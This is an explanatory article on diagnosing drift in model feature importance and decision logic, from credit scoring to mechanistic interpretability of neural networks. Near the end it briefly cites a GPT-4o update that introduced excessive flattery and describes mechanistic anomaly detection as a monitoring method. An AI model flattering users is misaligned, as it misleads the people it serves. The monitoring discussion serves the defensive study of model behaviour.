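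The crossed comparison can fail for the same reason. Suppose all the old applicants earned 20 to 40 thousand and all the new ones earn 60 to 80 thousand. A decision tree trained on the old applicants has no income splits above 40 thousand, so income does not affect its scores for the new ones. A tree trained on the new applicants has no income splits below 60 thousand. Income might have an importance of 6 for each tree on its own data, but its importance is 0 on the other tree's data. These zeros are correct, but they only describe how each tree scores people unlike those it was trained on. If the new model uses a feature that the lender did not record before, it also cannot run on the old applications.

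### Altering one feature at a time

To test whether the two versions treat income differently, the lender can raise each probe applicant's income by a fixed amount and compare how much each model's score changes. With the coefficients in the crossed comparison, raising x_1 by one unit adds 2 points under the old model and 1.5 under the new one, whichever applicants the lender uses. Researchers use similar alterations to measure an explanation's fidelity.

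For a model with branches, the effect depends on the applicant, so the lender should compare the two versions for each applicant. It also has to avoid changes that produce combinations of feature values no applicant could have. Changing one feature at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. If the score is the larger of x_1 and x_2, and both are 1, lowering only one to 0 leaves the score at 1, but lowering both reduces it to 0.

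The result describes the model, not what would happen to a person whose circumstances changed. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) distinguishes a real-world variable from the model input that records it. For example, someone who gets a raise may also start paying their bills on time.

### What to do when an alarm goes off

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes a sequence of tests for a different credit-risk alarm, a fall in how well the model's scores separate good borrowers from bad ones. The first test checks whether the fall exceeds both sampling error and a set threshold, such as 20%. The second checks whether a new mix of products explains the fall, and the third checks whether reweighting the old applicants does. Wang treats any remaining fall as evidence of model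 deterioration.

The tests gave the right answers in simulations. When the share of a high-risk group rose from 35% to 75%, the separation score fell from 51.3% to 21.5%, and reweighting the old data gave 20.7%, so the inputs explained the fall. In another simulation, where only the relation between scores and outcomes changed, the separation score fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, but reweighting gave 75.4%, so the inputs did not explain the fall.

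However, the classifier used for reweighting had an AUC of 0.644 in that second simulation, even though the inputs had the same distribution in both periods. Wang calls this close to uninformative, but a properly tested classifier should have scored about 0.5. A team can find the normal AUC for its own classifier by training it to distinguish two random halves of the old data.

Wang's procedure needs repayment outcomes and does not check whether anyone has replaced the model. It also removes the effects in a fixed order, so the shares depend on that order. For an importance alarm, the lender can begin with checks that don't require outcomes:

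1. Recompute the old ranking from the saved model, applicants and reference data, using today's software. If it doesn't match the ranking on record, the measurement has changed, and both periods need recomputing with one method and the same choice of reference data.
2. Calculate confidence intervals for the ranks in both periods. If the swap is within sampling error, wait for more applicants before looking for a cause.
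3. Run the probe set through the live system, and check the release records. If all the scores match and there has been no release, treat the model as frozen and go to step 6.
4. If the model has changed, check how far the old and new applicants overlap, then run the crossed comparison and report both orders of replacement.
5. Compare the new model's score changes with those from ordinary retraining. Look at the applicants with the largest changes, and alter individual features to see which ones the new model treats differently.
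6. Look for the source of any input drift. Start with missing values, changed units and other faults in the data pipeline, then compare products, advertising channels and branches of the model.
7. As outcomes arrive, compare loans of the same age and use reweighting to look for concept drift. Do this even if the earlier steps have explained the alarm, because they cannot detect it.

If the scores in step 3 differ and nobody can explain why, the lender should consider restoring the previous version while it investigates. The lender should fix any fault in the data pipeline before retraining the model, or the new version will learn from the faulty data. If the applicants really have changed, the model may not need changing, but the lender should check its accuracy for the groups that have grown.

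## What have studies on drifting data found?

Researchers have tracked feature importance in an emergency department during the COVID-19 pandemic, in payment fraud, in neural networks that learn one task after another, and in malware detection. Some kept the model frozen and others retrained it, so similar changes in importance can have different causes. The results also give some evidence on whether changes in importance can help predict a fall in accuracy.

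### A frozen model during the pandemic

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, built a model to predict which patients arriving at Southampton General Hospital's emergency department would be admitted. They trained gradient-boosted trees on 40,309 visits, then ran the model unchanged on 37,367 later visits from before the first UK lockdown and 4,726 from the weeks after it began. The model's AUC fell from 0.856 before the lockdown to 0.826 after it began.

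For each visit, the researchers took the absolute SHAP values, rescaled them to sum to 1, and averaged the results by week. Respiration rate, mode of arrival and the "triage discriminator" (a field for details of the complaint) became more important. The number of existing conditions and the two fields for the complaint itself became less important.

The model was frozen, but the patient records had changed. Fewer patients walked in, and those who arrived by other means, such as ambulance, were generally sicker. Staff recorded vital signs for a larger share of patients, so respiration rate could have gained importance simply because the field was empty less often. The hospital's system also had no category for COVID-19 at first. Staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and noted respiratory symptoms under the triage discriminator, so the complaint fields became less informative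 and the discriminator became more informative.

Duckworth and colleagues attribute the changes to the patients and to hospital procedures, which is the right interpretation for a frozen model. The rescaling complicates the weekly figures, because a feature's share can rise when another feature contributes less. If two features each contribute 2 points to a score, each has a share of 50%. If the first drops to 1 point, the second's share rises to 67%, although its contribution is the same. Vital signs and the triage discriminator also rose in the figures before rescaling, so rescaling can't fully explain their increase.

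Duckworth and colleagues also propose that falling accuracy with stable attributions directly indicates concept drift. This rule is wrong in general, because input drift alone can produce the same pattern, as in Taly and Sato's example with two yes-or-no features. Duckworth and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally detect concept drift.

### Many small shifts in fraud data

The pandemic changed the patients and may also have changed which of them the hospital admitted. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) looked for a cleaner case, with input drift but no concept drift. Ozechi trained an isolation forest on the earliest 354,324 transactions in a public fraud dataset and applied it unchanged to four later windows of 59,054 transactions each.

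An isolation forest splits the data at random until each transaction is alone in its group, and treats those that separate after few splits as suspicious. It does not need labels showing which transactions were fraudulent. The explanation method, ExIFFI, follows a transaction down each tree and credits the feature used at each split, giving more credit if the split leaves the transaction in a much smaller group.

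Depending on the window, between 54% and 70% of the 376 features differed significantly from the training period. With samples this large, however, a gap of about 0.006 between two cumulative distributions is already significant at the 5% level. The median feature's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the training period was less than 0.001, whereas two distributions with no overlap would score at least 0.69. Most features had therefore barely changed, which is consistent with the fairly stable ranking, whose rank correlation between adjacent windows was 0.81 to 0.83.

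Some of the remaining disagreement may be noise. The top five features accounted for only about 18% of the total importance. Hundreds of others shared the rest, and many of them were presumably almost tied. Comparing two random halves of the same window would show how much the ranking moves without any drift. The correlations are also between neighbouring windows, so small changes in the same direction could have added up by the fourth window.

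Ozechi's two tests did not detect concept drift. In one, a separate random forest trained to recognise fraud did not perform significantly worse in the later windows. In the other, a classifier distinguished old transactions from new ones with 68–70% accuracy, and adding fraud labels improved this by at most about one percentage point. But only 3–4% of the transactions were fraudulent, so even a complete change in what fraud looks like would barely affect a classifier's accuracy across all transactions. Concept drift may therefore have occurred without being detected.

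### Did the explanations become less faithful?

Ozechi's main finding is about fidelity, or how well an explanation matches what the model does when someone alters the named features. For each transaction, Ozechi replaced the five features that ExIFFI ranked highest with their medians from the training period and measured the relative change in the forest's score. A larger change means the features matter more to the model. Across different numbers of features, replacing ExIFFI's choices changed the score 12 to 24 times as much as replacing random ones, so the explanations did contain information about the model.

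For the frozen forest, the average change fell from 3.49% in the first window to 3.17% in the fourth, a relative drop of 9.1%. Ozechi concludes that explanations can lose fidelity even if the model stays the same. However, the measure depends on the inputs as well as the explanation.

Suppose a model's output is 2x plus a constant. An explanation that names x is exactly right. If the median of x is 0, replacing x with its median changes the output by 2|x|. When the average of |x| falls from 10 to 9, the average change in output falls 10%, from 20 to 18, even though the explanation is as good as before.

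The paper's other results suggest that something similar happened with the fraud data. Ozechi also trained a forest on the fourth window alone and tested it on all four:

| | First window | Fourth window |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen forest | 3.49% | 3.17% |
| Forest trained on the fourth window | 3.06% | 2.89% |

The new forest had its lowest value on the fourth window. It should have done best there if explanations lost fidelity as the data moved away from a forest's training data. The later transactions seem to produce smaller changes whichever forest scores them.

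These four numbers can also be used to divide the total fall of 0.60 percentage points, from 3.49% to 2.89%, between the new inputs and the new model. Averaged over the two orders in which the inputs and model can be replaced, the new inputs account for 0.245 points and the new model for 0.355. The frozen forest had a higher value than every retrained one in all four windows, so by this measure retraining did not make a model's own explanations more faithful.

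A better measure would divide the change by the largest change that any five features could cause. In the example with 2x, the result would be 100% in both periods. The frozen forest's decision rule stayed the same, so neither version of the measure could show that it had changed.

### Using an old explanation for a new model

Ozechi tested whether an explanation from before an update still describes the updated model. Ozechi replaced the features named in the frozen forest's explanations and measured how far a retrained forest's score moved. It moved 72–77% as far as when the features came from the retrained forest's own explanations, and 14 to 16 times as far as when they were chosen at random. Both sets of explanations were for the same transactions, so the gap between their effects comes from the difference between the forests.

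That difference could arise without drift. Isolation forests split at random, so two forests trained on the same data would also identify somewhat different features. The gap was 25% in the first window and 28% in the last, with no clear trend. This is consistent with most of the gap coming from retraining itself, but confirming that would require a baseline comparing forests trained on the same data with different random seeds.

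The paper describes the retraining data in two ways. According to its methods, each new forest learned from a single window, but the results on old explanations refer to forests trained on all the data up to that window. These seem to have been different forests, since the first window's forest has a fidelity of 3.28% with its own explanations in one set of results and 3.6% in the other. If the forests used cumulative data, they shared most of it with the frozen forest. Old explanations might then describe a model trained only on recent transactions less well than the 72–77% implies. The results also cover only one dataset, one type of model and one explanation method.

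### Networks that learn in stages

In continual learning, a neural network learns from one batch of data after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues (2024), in *Drifting explanations in continual learning*, trained networks to recognise ten classes of image or spoken word, two classes at a time. They compared each network's explanations with those of an offline network of the same type, trained on all the data at once. They used the same test examples from the first two classes for both networks, so any difference in the explanations can't come from the inputs.

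A network for handwritten digits with no protection against forgetting ended with an accuracy of 20%, compared with 97% for the offline network. Even for images of the first two digits it had learned, its attributions pointed strongly towards the last two. In this case, the changed attributions reflected a changed and much worse decision rule. Replay, a common remedy that mixes stored examples from earlier batches into each new one, raised the accuracy to 85% and usually brought the attributions closer to those of the offline network.

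The results were less clear for a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence step by step and learns what to remember. The researchers tested it on spoken words with two kinds of replay, and explained it with SHAP and with DeepLIFT, a method that compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input. The table shows how far the attributions for the first class were from those of the offline network:

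| Training of the LSTM | Accuracy | Explanation drift, SHAP | Explanation drift, DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 18% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Experience replay | 90% | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Gradient-based replay | 84% | 1.47 | 0.15 |

Replay moved the SHAP explanations further from those of the offline network but moved the DeepLIFT explanations closer. *A Protocol for Continual Explanation of SHAP* (Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported the SHAP result as specific to fully trained recurrent networks. The DeepLIFT figures suggest that it also depends on the attribution method.

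The drift measure itself has little to do with rankings. For K features, it is

explanation drift = (1/K) × (sum of positive attributions − the same sum for the offline network)²

If one network assigns an attribution of 1 to the first feature and 0 to the second, and the other network swaps these values, the drift is zero even though the ranking has reversed. If every attribution doubles, the drift rises but the ranking stays the same.

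A second measure compares the attributions within small neighbourhoods, so their location does affect the result. By this measure, the SHAP drift for the LSTM's first class was 0.52 both with and without experience replay, despite the large difference in accuracy. With experience replay, four types of network had accuracies of 90–94% on spoken words, but their drift for the first class ranged from 0.08 to 0.52.

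Cossu and colleagues conclude that similar accuracy does not guarantee similar explanations. They also note that different training runs can produce different explanations even outside continual learning. Measuring how much of the drift comes from learning in stages would require comparing it with the difference in explanations between two offline networks trained from different random starting points.

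### Do changes in importance predict a loss of accuracy?

Attributions would be most useful to a monitoring team if they changed before accuracy fell. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, tested this on six families of malware. They trained small decision trees on ten features of program files, with new trees for every two-month window. They turned each tree into a list of rules and calculated

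importance of j = sum over the rules of (conditions that use feature j / all conditions in the rule)

then rescaled the importances to sum to 1. Finally, they checked whether the change in importances between consecutive windows correlated with the change in accuracy in the window after that.

This kind of importance depends only on the tree's rules, so input drift cannot alter it unless someone retrains the tree. But a change in how the rules are written can alter it even if the tree still makes the same prediction for every input. Each new tree also learned from new files, so a change in importance could reflect new malware behaviour, a different mix of files, or unstable training.

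When the trees had to distinguish two malware families, the similarity of the old and new importances best tracked the change in accuracy. The rank correlation averaged 0.42 but ranged from 0.09 to 0.81 across families. When the trees had to distinguish malware from harmless programs, the best measure was the total absolute change in importance. Its correlation averaged −0.22, but was 0.80 for one family and −0.85 for another. Accuracy for four of the six families was around 98% in that test, which left little change to predict. With two-week windows, the best average correlation was only 0.11.

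The meaning of the positive correlation of 0.42 is unclear because Kalný and colleagues do not define the sign of the "accuracy difference". If a positive value is a gain, accuracy fell more after larger changes in the importances, as one would expect. If it is a loss, accuracy fell most after the smallest changes. The negative average in the test with harmless programs fits the first reading, since the measure used there increases with the amount of change.

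Even on that reading, the evidence is weak. The researchers picked the best measures after seeing the results, and they report no p-values. With seven pairs of windows, for example, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the six families exceeded that. When the trees distinguished two families, changes in importance correlated almost as strongly with input drift (0.35 to 0.39, ignoring the sign) as with accuracy. An alarm based on changes in importance would therefore not reliably separate harmless drift from harmful drift.

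Kalný and colleagues also compared their approach with Transcendent, an existing method that rejects files unlike those the model was trained on. On average, Transcendent's rejection rate correlated less strongly with the change in accuracy (0.23) than the importances did, but it correlated much more strongly for some pairs of families. For one pair, the correlation was 0.85, compared with 0.36 for the importances. The researchers suggest using both signals together.

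The two frozen models give mixed evidence. In Southampton, the patients and the hospital's operations had already changed in the first weeks of March 2020, before the AUC fell significantly. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that tracking attributions could prompt retraining before accuracy suffers much. But respiration rate also became more important in December 2019, perhaps because of flu, and the model's performance stayed stable until the pandemic. An alarm in December might have usefully signalled respiratory illness, but it would have been a false warning about accuracy. The study does not report how often such warnings would occur.

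The answer can also depend on which measure of accuracy a team uses. During the lockdown, the Southampton model's average precision rose while its AUC fell. Precision is the share of predicted admissions that are correct, and it rose because the hospital was admitting a larger proportion of the patients who came.

In the fraud data, the frozen forest's ranking was fairly stable from one window to the next, but the model became much worse at finding fraud. The area under its precision–recall curve, which summarises precision at different rates of detection, fell by 46% between the first and fourth windows. The share of fraudulent transactions fell by 13%, which would lower this measure somewhat, but probably not by nearly half. A team that watched only the ranking could easily have missed the decline. The hospital experiment on operating-room times connected attributions to errors, but only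 by using the true outcomes.

In *Explainability and Interpretability in Concept and Data Drift*, a review of 82 studies, Pelosi, Cacciagrano and Piangerelli (2025) make the much stronger claim that shifts in attribution signal drift two to five times earlier than accuracy does, but they give no source for the figure. They also credit Duckworth and colleagues with dashboards that picked out unusual patients days before overall performance fell and prompted hospitals to allocate intensive care beds in advance. But the Southampton study by Duckworth and colleagues analysed past records in weekly groups and describes no such intervention. Pelosi and colleagues also note that the papers they reviewed do not directly provide evidence of benefits such as better reliability or lower maintenance costs.

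The review is more useful as a survey of methods. Only five of the 82 studies used an explicit measure of interpretability, and no two used the same one, which makes their results hard to compare. Pelosi and colleagues included only studies that offered a way of explaining drift, so they left out one that found fixed explanations get worse under drift but proposed no remedy. The 82 studies show how much interest there is in explaining drift, but not how many researchers have tested whether explanations remain reliable when the data change.

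The studies with measurements differ in what they can separate:

| Study | Model | Inputs | Use of true outcomes | What a change in the explanations shows | What the design cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duckworth and colleagues | Frozen | New patients | Training and accuracy | Input drift | Input drift and concept drift as causes of the lower AUC |
| Ozechi, frozen forest | Frozen | New transactions | Accuracy and tests for concept drift | Input drift | Less faithful explanations and inputs that produce smaller changes in score |
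| Ozechi, old explanations | Retrained | Same transactions for both explanations | None | A difference between the forests | The effect of new training data and the randomness of retraining |
| Cossu and colleagues | Trained in stages or all at once | Same examples for both networks | Training and accuracy | A difference between the networks | The effect of learning in stages and the random starting point |
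| Kalný and colleagues | Retrained every window | New files | Training and accuracy | A tree with different rules | Input drift, concept drift, unstable training and a new way of writing the same function |

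## What counts as a changed decision logic?

So far, "decision logic" has meant the function f that turns an applicant's features into a score. An engineer can test that definition by running old applications through the live model. But a risk officer who asks whether the logic has changed may have something else in mind. There are at least four candidates:

- The function on all possible inputs. The logic is the same if every conceivable applicant would get the same score as before.
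- The function on inputs that occur. The logic is the same if the people who actually apply would get the same scores as before.
- The features relied on. The logic is the same if the scores depend on the same features to the same degree.
- The internal computation. The logic is the same if the model goes through the same steps to reach a score.

### Applying the four definitions

Three of the test cases are familiar. In one, the model f = 2x_1 + x_2 stays the same, but the ranking reverses because the values of x_1 become less spread out and those of x_2 more spread out. In another, the share of applicants with a credit file falls from 80% to 20%, so a frozen model scores most people on income instead of repayment history. In the third, retraining replaces declared income with bank deposits, and the two have a correlation of 0.99.

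The remaining case is a decision tree that an engineer rearranges without changing its outputs. Suppose the lender approves only applicants with a clean history and a high income. The original tree checks history first, and checks income only if the history is clean. The rearranged tree checks income first. Both trees give the same decision for every applicant, but the rearranged tree refuses someone with a poor history and a low income after checking income rather than history. If the lender's refusal letters quote the last check, this person will get a different letter.

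| Case | All possible inputs | Inputs that occur | Features relied on | Internal computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed spread | Same | Same | Same effect per unit, different ranking | Same |
| Another branch in use | Same | Same | Different on average | Same steps available, different ones in use |
| Correlated features swapped | Different | Almost the same | Different | Different |
| Tree restructured | Same | Same | Same | Different |

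No two definitions agree on all four cases, and each has a weakness.

The definition based on all possible inputs is the strictest about outputs, but a lender can rarely check it in full. A model with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million possible inputs, so the lender could run them all. A model with 100 such features has more than 10³⁰, which is too many to run.

The definition based on inputs that occur is easier to check, but its result can change even if neither model does. The income and deposits models give nearly the same scores now, but they would stop doing so if the two features were no longer correlated. Similarly, in the branch case, if people with a credit file stopped applying, the function on inputs that occur would become "the score equals income".

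Whether a model's reliance on its features has changed depends on how we measure it. In the spread case, adding one unit to x_1 still adds 2 points, but the mean absolute attribution of x_1 has fallen because x_1 now varies less. In the tree case, interventional Shapley values can't change, because they depend only on f, the applicants and the reference data, but measures that use the tree's structure can. For example, the rule-counting importance that Kalný and colleagues used for malware is 0.67 for history and 0.33 for income in the original tree, and the reverse in the rearranged tree, even though every applicant gets the same decision.

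Under the definition based on internal computation, a purely technical change, such as a faster version of the same arithmetic, would also count as a changed decision logic. An engineer debugging the system may care about such a change, but an applicant has no reason to.

### Two views of the branch case

The hardest case is when more applicants fall under another branch. Each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the lender refuses everyone who scores −1, it refuses half of all applicants in both periods. At first, it refuses 40% of applicants for a poor repayment history and 10% for a low income. After the share of applicants with a credit file falls, it refuses 10% for a poor repayment history and 40% for a low income.

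On one view, the logic is the whole conditional rule, which uses repayment history for people with a file and income for everyone else. That rule hasn't changed, so everyone who applied in March would have got the same decision in January. Similarly, a hospital with separate procedures for adults and children doesn't adopt a new procedure when more children arrive. If a new mix of cases changed the logic, the logic would change a little every day, and nobody could approve a version of it.

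On the other view, the decision logic is the set of reasons that actually determine decisions. Most refusals used to be based on repayment history and most are now based on income, so the description of how this lender decides has to change. This view seems even more natural if every applicant had a credit file at launch. The income branch would then have decided no applications, and perhaps nobody would have tested it. When the first applicants without a file arrived, the lender would start refusing people for a reason it had never used before.

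Someone who holds the whole-rule view could object that there may not be any branches. The same function can be written on one line:

score = c × repayment history + (1 − c) × income

where c is 1 for applicants with a file and 0 for the rest. In this form, the change is ordinary input drift in c, much like the change in spread.

But the two cases differ however we write the function. In the branch case, the average effect of an extra unit of repayment history falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while in the spread case the effect of x_1 in the linear model stays the same. So we can say that the reasons have changed only in the branch case.

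If a model's logic is defined as the reasons in use, almost any input drift changes the logic of a nonlinear model. For example, if f = x², the effect of a small increase in x is about 2x per unit, so the average effect triples when the mean of x moves from 1 to 3. Anyone who uses this definition needs to decide how large a change matters.

I don't think one view has to win, because they suit people with different questions. An auditor who approved the January version needs to know whether that approval covers the model running in March. The whole-rule view suits this purpose, and the auditor can check it with a probe set. (The auditor may still want more tests. If 80% of the original test cases had a credit file, they provided much less evidence about the income branch, which now decides most applications.)

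A journalist or a head of lending who asks why the lender now refuses a different kind of applicant needs to know which reasons now determine its decisions. The lender could explain that the rule is the same, but far more applicants have no credit file, so income now decides most cases. Saying only that the model has not changed would be true but would not answer the question. An individual who asks about their own refusal needs only the branch of the rule that applied to them.

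### When are two networks mechanistically similar?

A lender can read the branches of a small decision tree, but a neural network has no branches to read. Researchers have proposed ways of defining its "mechanisms". *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of two equally accurate image classifiers, one of which recognises objects by their shape and the other by their background.

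Their definition assumes that independent attributes, such as shape and background, generate each image. An intervention sets one attribute to a chosen value and leaves the others alone. A network is invariant to that intervention if it doesn't increase the network's average loss:

loss on the original data = average loss after setting attribute i to random values

Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions. The shape network is invariant to changes in the background and the background network isn't, so they are mechanistically dissimilar.

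This definition is a version of the "features relied on" definition and resembles permutation importance. Despite its name, it does not depend on the network's internal structure. By this test, the restructured tree is similar to the original. The income and deposits models are dissimilar, provided that the interventions can alter each feature separately. The definition is also all-or-nothing. A network that loses one percentage point of accuracy when the background changes counts as similar to one that loses 50, because neither is invariant.

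Lubana and colleagues connect this definition to the networks' weights. Take two trained networks with weights θ_1 and θ_2, and move along the straight line between them:

weights at t = (1 − t) θ_1 + t θ_2, with t from 0 to 1

If the loss rises above the line between the two endpoints' losses, there is a barrier. Lubana and colleagues argue that a barrier means the networks have different mechanisms, unless they differ only in the order of their units. In one test, they added a small box to each training image at a position that gave away the correct label. A network trained on these images did much worse when they moved the boxes at random, while a network trained without boxes did as well as before. They found curved paths of low loss between the two networks but no straight ones.

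Fine-tuning often produces a network with no barrier between it and the original. Lubana and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data may not remove a network's reliance on a feature such as the background. Retraining therefore may not change the decision rule in the intended way.

However, the absence of a barrier does not prove that the mechanisms are the same. Suppose x_1 is income, x_2 is deposits, and the true outcome is income plus random noise. The model halfway between f = x_1 and f = x_2 is 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2. Its mean squared error is 1.005, below the two models' average of 1.01. There is no barrier anywhere on the line between the two models, even though one relies only on income and the other only on deposits.

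### Does a frozen network compute differently on new inputs?

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, offers a more direct way to examine the internal computation. Researchers look for a circuit, a small set of a network's components and connections that is enough to reproduce its behaviour on some task. A typical method works as follows:

1. Run the network on a normal input, and on a corrupted one that lacks the information needed for the answer.
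2. Replace the signal along one connection with the signal from the corrupted run.
3. If the output barely changes, discard the connection. Otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat for the other connections. Those that remain form the circuit.

A circuit depends on the inputs as well as the network, just as an importance ranking does. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, point out that the path an input takes through a network depends on the network and that input, not on which dataset the input came from. They define "circuit drift" as a change between two datasets in the circuit for the same image class. In a frozen network, circuit drift can only come from new kinds of input or from the method that finds the circuits.

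Banerjee and colleagues compared 48 image classifiers on pictures in four styles, such as photographs and sketches. Networks whose circuits stayed similar across styles, and distinct between classes, tended to be more accurate on a style they had not seen in training. The rank correlation between this circuit measure and accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures based on the networks' activations. The circuit measure helps in choosing between networks, but it doesn't show what happens inside one network as its inputs drift. In another experiment, the circuits differed more as the style gradually changed, but the researchers trained new networks for each step, so the inputs and the model changed together.

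*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined a case of pure input drift, in which the inputs changed but the task and each network stayed the same. It used five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after A B C D, some other words and then A B C again, the right answer is D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control group, and searched for circuits three times in each condition.

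In the largest model, circuits for different bands shared only 37% of the connections that appeared in either. Circuits from two searches within the same band shared only 39%, so most of the difference came from the search itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the connections that appeared in only one condition's circuits to those common to all conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the condition the added connections came from and by 0.733 on the others. The supposedly specialised connections helped with every kind of word, which the researchers call "phantom specialization".

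To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks on a task much like the branch case, in which the first token of the prompt selects one of two rules. After one token, the network should copy an answer from the prompt, and after the other, it should ignore the prompt and use a table memorised in training. They confirmed in six networks that the two rules used different components, then ran the same analysis on those networks.

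| Network and comparison | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Share of the benefit that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters, word frequency | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters, word frequency | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |
| Small networks, two rules | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Inspecting the model's internals can therefore distinguish drift that activates another part of the rule from drift that doesn't. An importance ranking can't make this distinction on its own, because it reverses in both the spread case and the branch case.

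The results also depend on how researchers test a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search discarded. In the Pythia experiments, this raised the shared circuit's apparent accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85, enough to make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete. Each condition's connections also had a small advantage, of 0.016 to 0.029, on that condition's own inputs. This advantage disappeared when the researchers set the discarded signals to zero instead of taking them from a corrupted run, but zeroing them also left the three largest models with almost no accuracy to compare.

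Drift in word frequency may have little effect on the computation. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) changed the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and found larger differences. They tested whether a circuit found on one variant still explained the same frozen model on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

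One of the tasks was to remember which object is in which box. A circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than a fully disabled one. If users began to ask about objects later in the list, an explanation based on this circuit would become inaccurate even though the model had not changed.

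The overlap between circuits was again a weak predictor of whether they transferred. Pairs that transferred in neither direction had a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. In Pythia, the circuits from two searches on the same kind of input sometimes overlapped less than that. Testing each circuit on the other inputs is safer than comparing lists of connections.

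Rai and colleagues also show how a single circuit can hide a branch. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A researcher couldn't tell from those two scores that the circuit combined two mechanisms. Someone who looked for one circuit in a lender's network using applicants with and without credit files could miss a branch in the same way. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the inputs by their internal attributions first, then looking for a separate circuit in each group.

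### Comparing a network before and after fine-tuning

After retraining, the lender wants to compare two networks, not two sets of inputs. A mechanism can survive even when training changes the weights. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) follows a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model as its training continues on a different collection of web text. Five attention heads (components that move information between words) were responsible for continuing repeated sequences, and they still did this 8,000 training steps later. The paper notes that more distant data, such as code or other languages, might have changed them.

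Model diffing is a broader comparison of two networks' internal features. A common tool is the crosscoder, a separate network that learns to describe the activity of both models using one list of features. Each feature has a strength in each model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that these strengths let researchers sort features into those found only in the original model, only in the fine-tuned model, or in both.

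Unlike a probe set, model diffing doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what has changed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that it could, hypothetically, have flagged the excessive flattery introduced by OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release. Comparing the two versions' answers could have shown it too, but only if the test questions invited flattery.

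Crosscoders can also report differences that do not exist. Their training includes a penalty that keeps the descriptions short, and this can erase a weak feature from one of the models. As a simplified example, suppose a feature has a true strength of 1 in the new model and 0.1 in the old one, and the crosscoder picks each strength w to minimise

(true strength − w)² + 0.3w

with w at least 0. The best values are 0.85 for the new model and 0 for the old one. The feature now looks exclusive to the new model, although both have it.

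It is also possible to miss a real change in the rule. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to find the subtle changes that fine-tuning on a narrow task produces. A lender's monthly retraining might well make changes of that size, so finding no new features would be weak evidence that the rule is the same.

Even a real difference between features may not matter to applicants. The new model could represent income differently and, like the restructured tree, still give everyone the same score. To find out, the lender would have to alter the new feature inside the network and see whether any scores changed.

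### Rules that arrive in the prompt

Large language models complicate the distinction between a frozen model and a changed rule. Suppose the lender uses one to score applications, with a prompt that begins by telling it to rely mainly on repayment history. In March, someone replaces "repayment history" with "income". The weights stay the same, but almost every applicant's score may change.

Whether this is a rule change depends on what we count as the input. Write p for the lender's instructions and x for the application:

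score = f(p, x)

I think the edit to p is better described as a changed rule than as input drift, because an application in March would get a different score from an identical one in February. The lender chooses p and the applicant can't control it, so from the applicant's side the rule is the function that takes x to f(p, x) with p held fixed, and changing p changes the rule. If p is instead treated as an input alongside x, f is frozen and the edit is input drift.

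The rule could also change without anyone editing the instructions. If the system automatically adds ten recent decisions to the prompt as examples, p changes whenever the examples do, and every applicant's score could depend on who applied just before. The lender can detect this by running its probe set with the live prompt. A saved copy of the old prompt would produce the old scores and hide the change.

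The experiment with two rules and a cue token is a small version of this situation. Less obvious changes in a prompt can also alter the internal computation. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt on a task with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", where the answer is "Mary". The circuits clustered by prompt structure. When the two names at the start swapped places, one important attention head received a markedly different signal, although the task was the same and the model still answered correctly.

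Even the order of two names can change which steps the model takes, so a definition based on internal computation would set off alarms constantly in a system that reads free text. For most monitoring purposes, it makes more sense to check whether the scores respond to the same facts about the applicant.

### Did this output arise for the usual reasons?

A team may care less about a model's overall logic than about one suspicious decision. Mechanistic anomaly detection tests whether an output arose from the network's normal internal processes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a setup in which the team has a trusted set of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. For each new input, a detector checks whether the mechanisms behind the output also operate on the trusted set.

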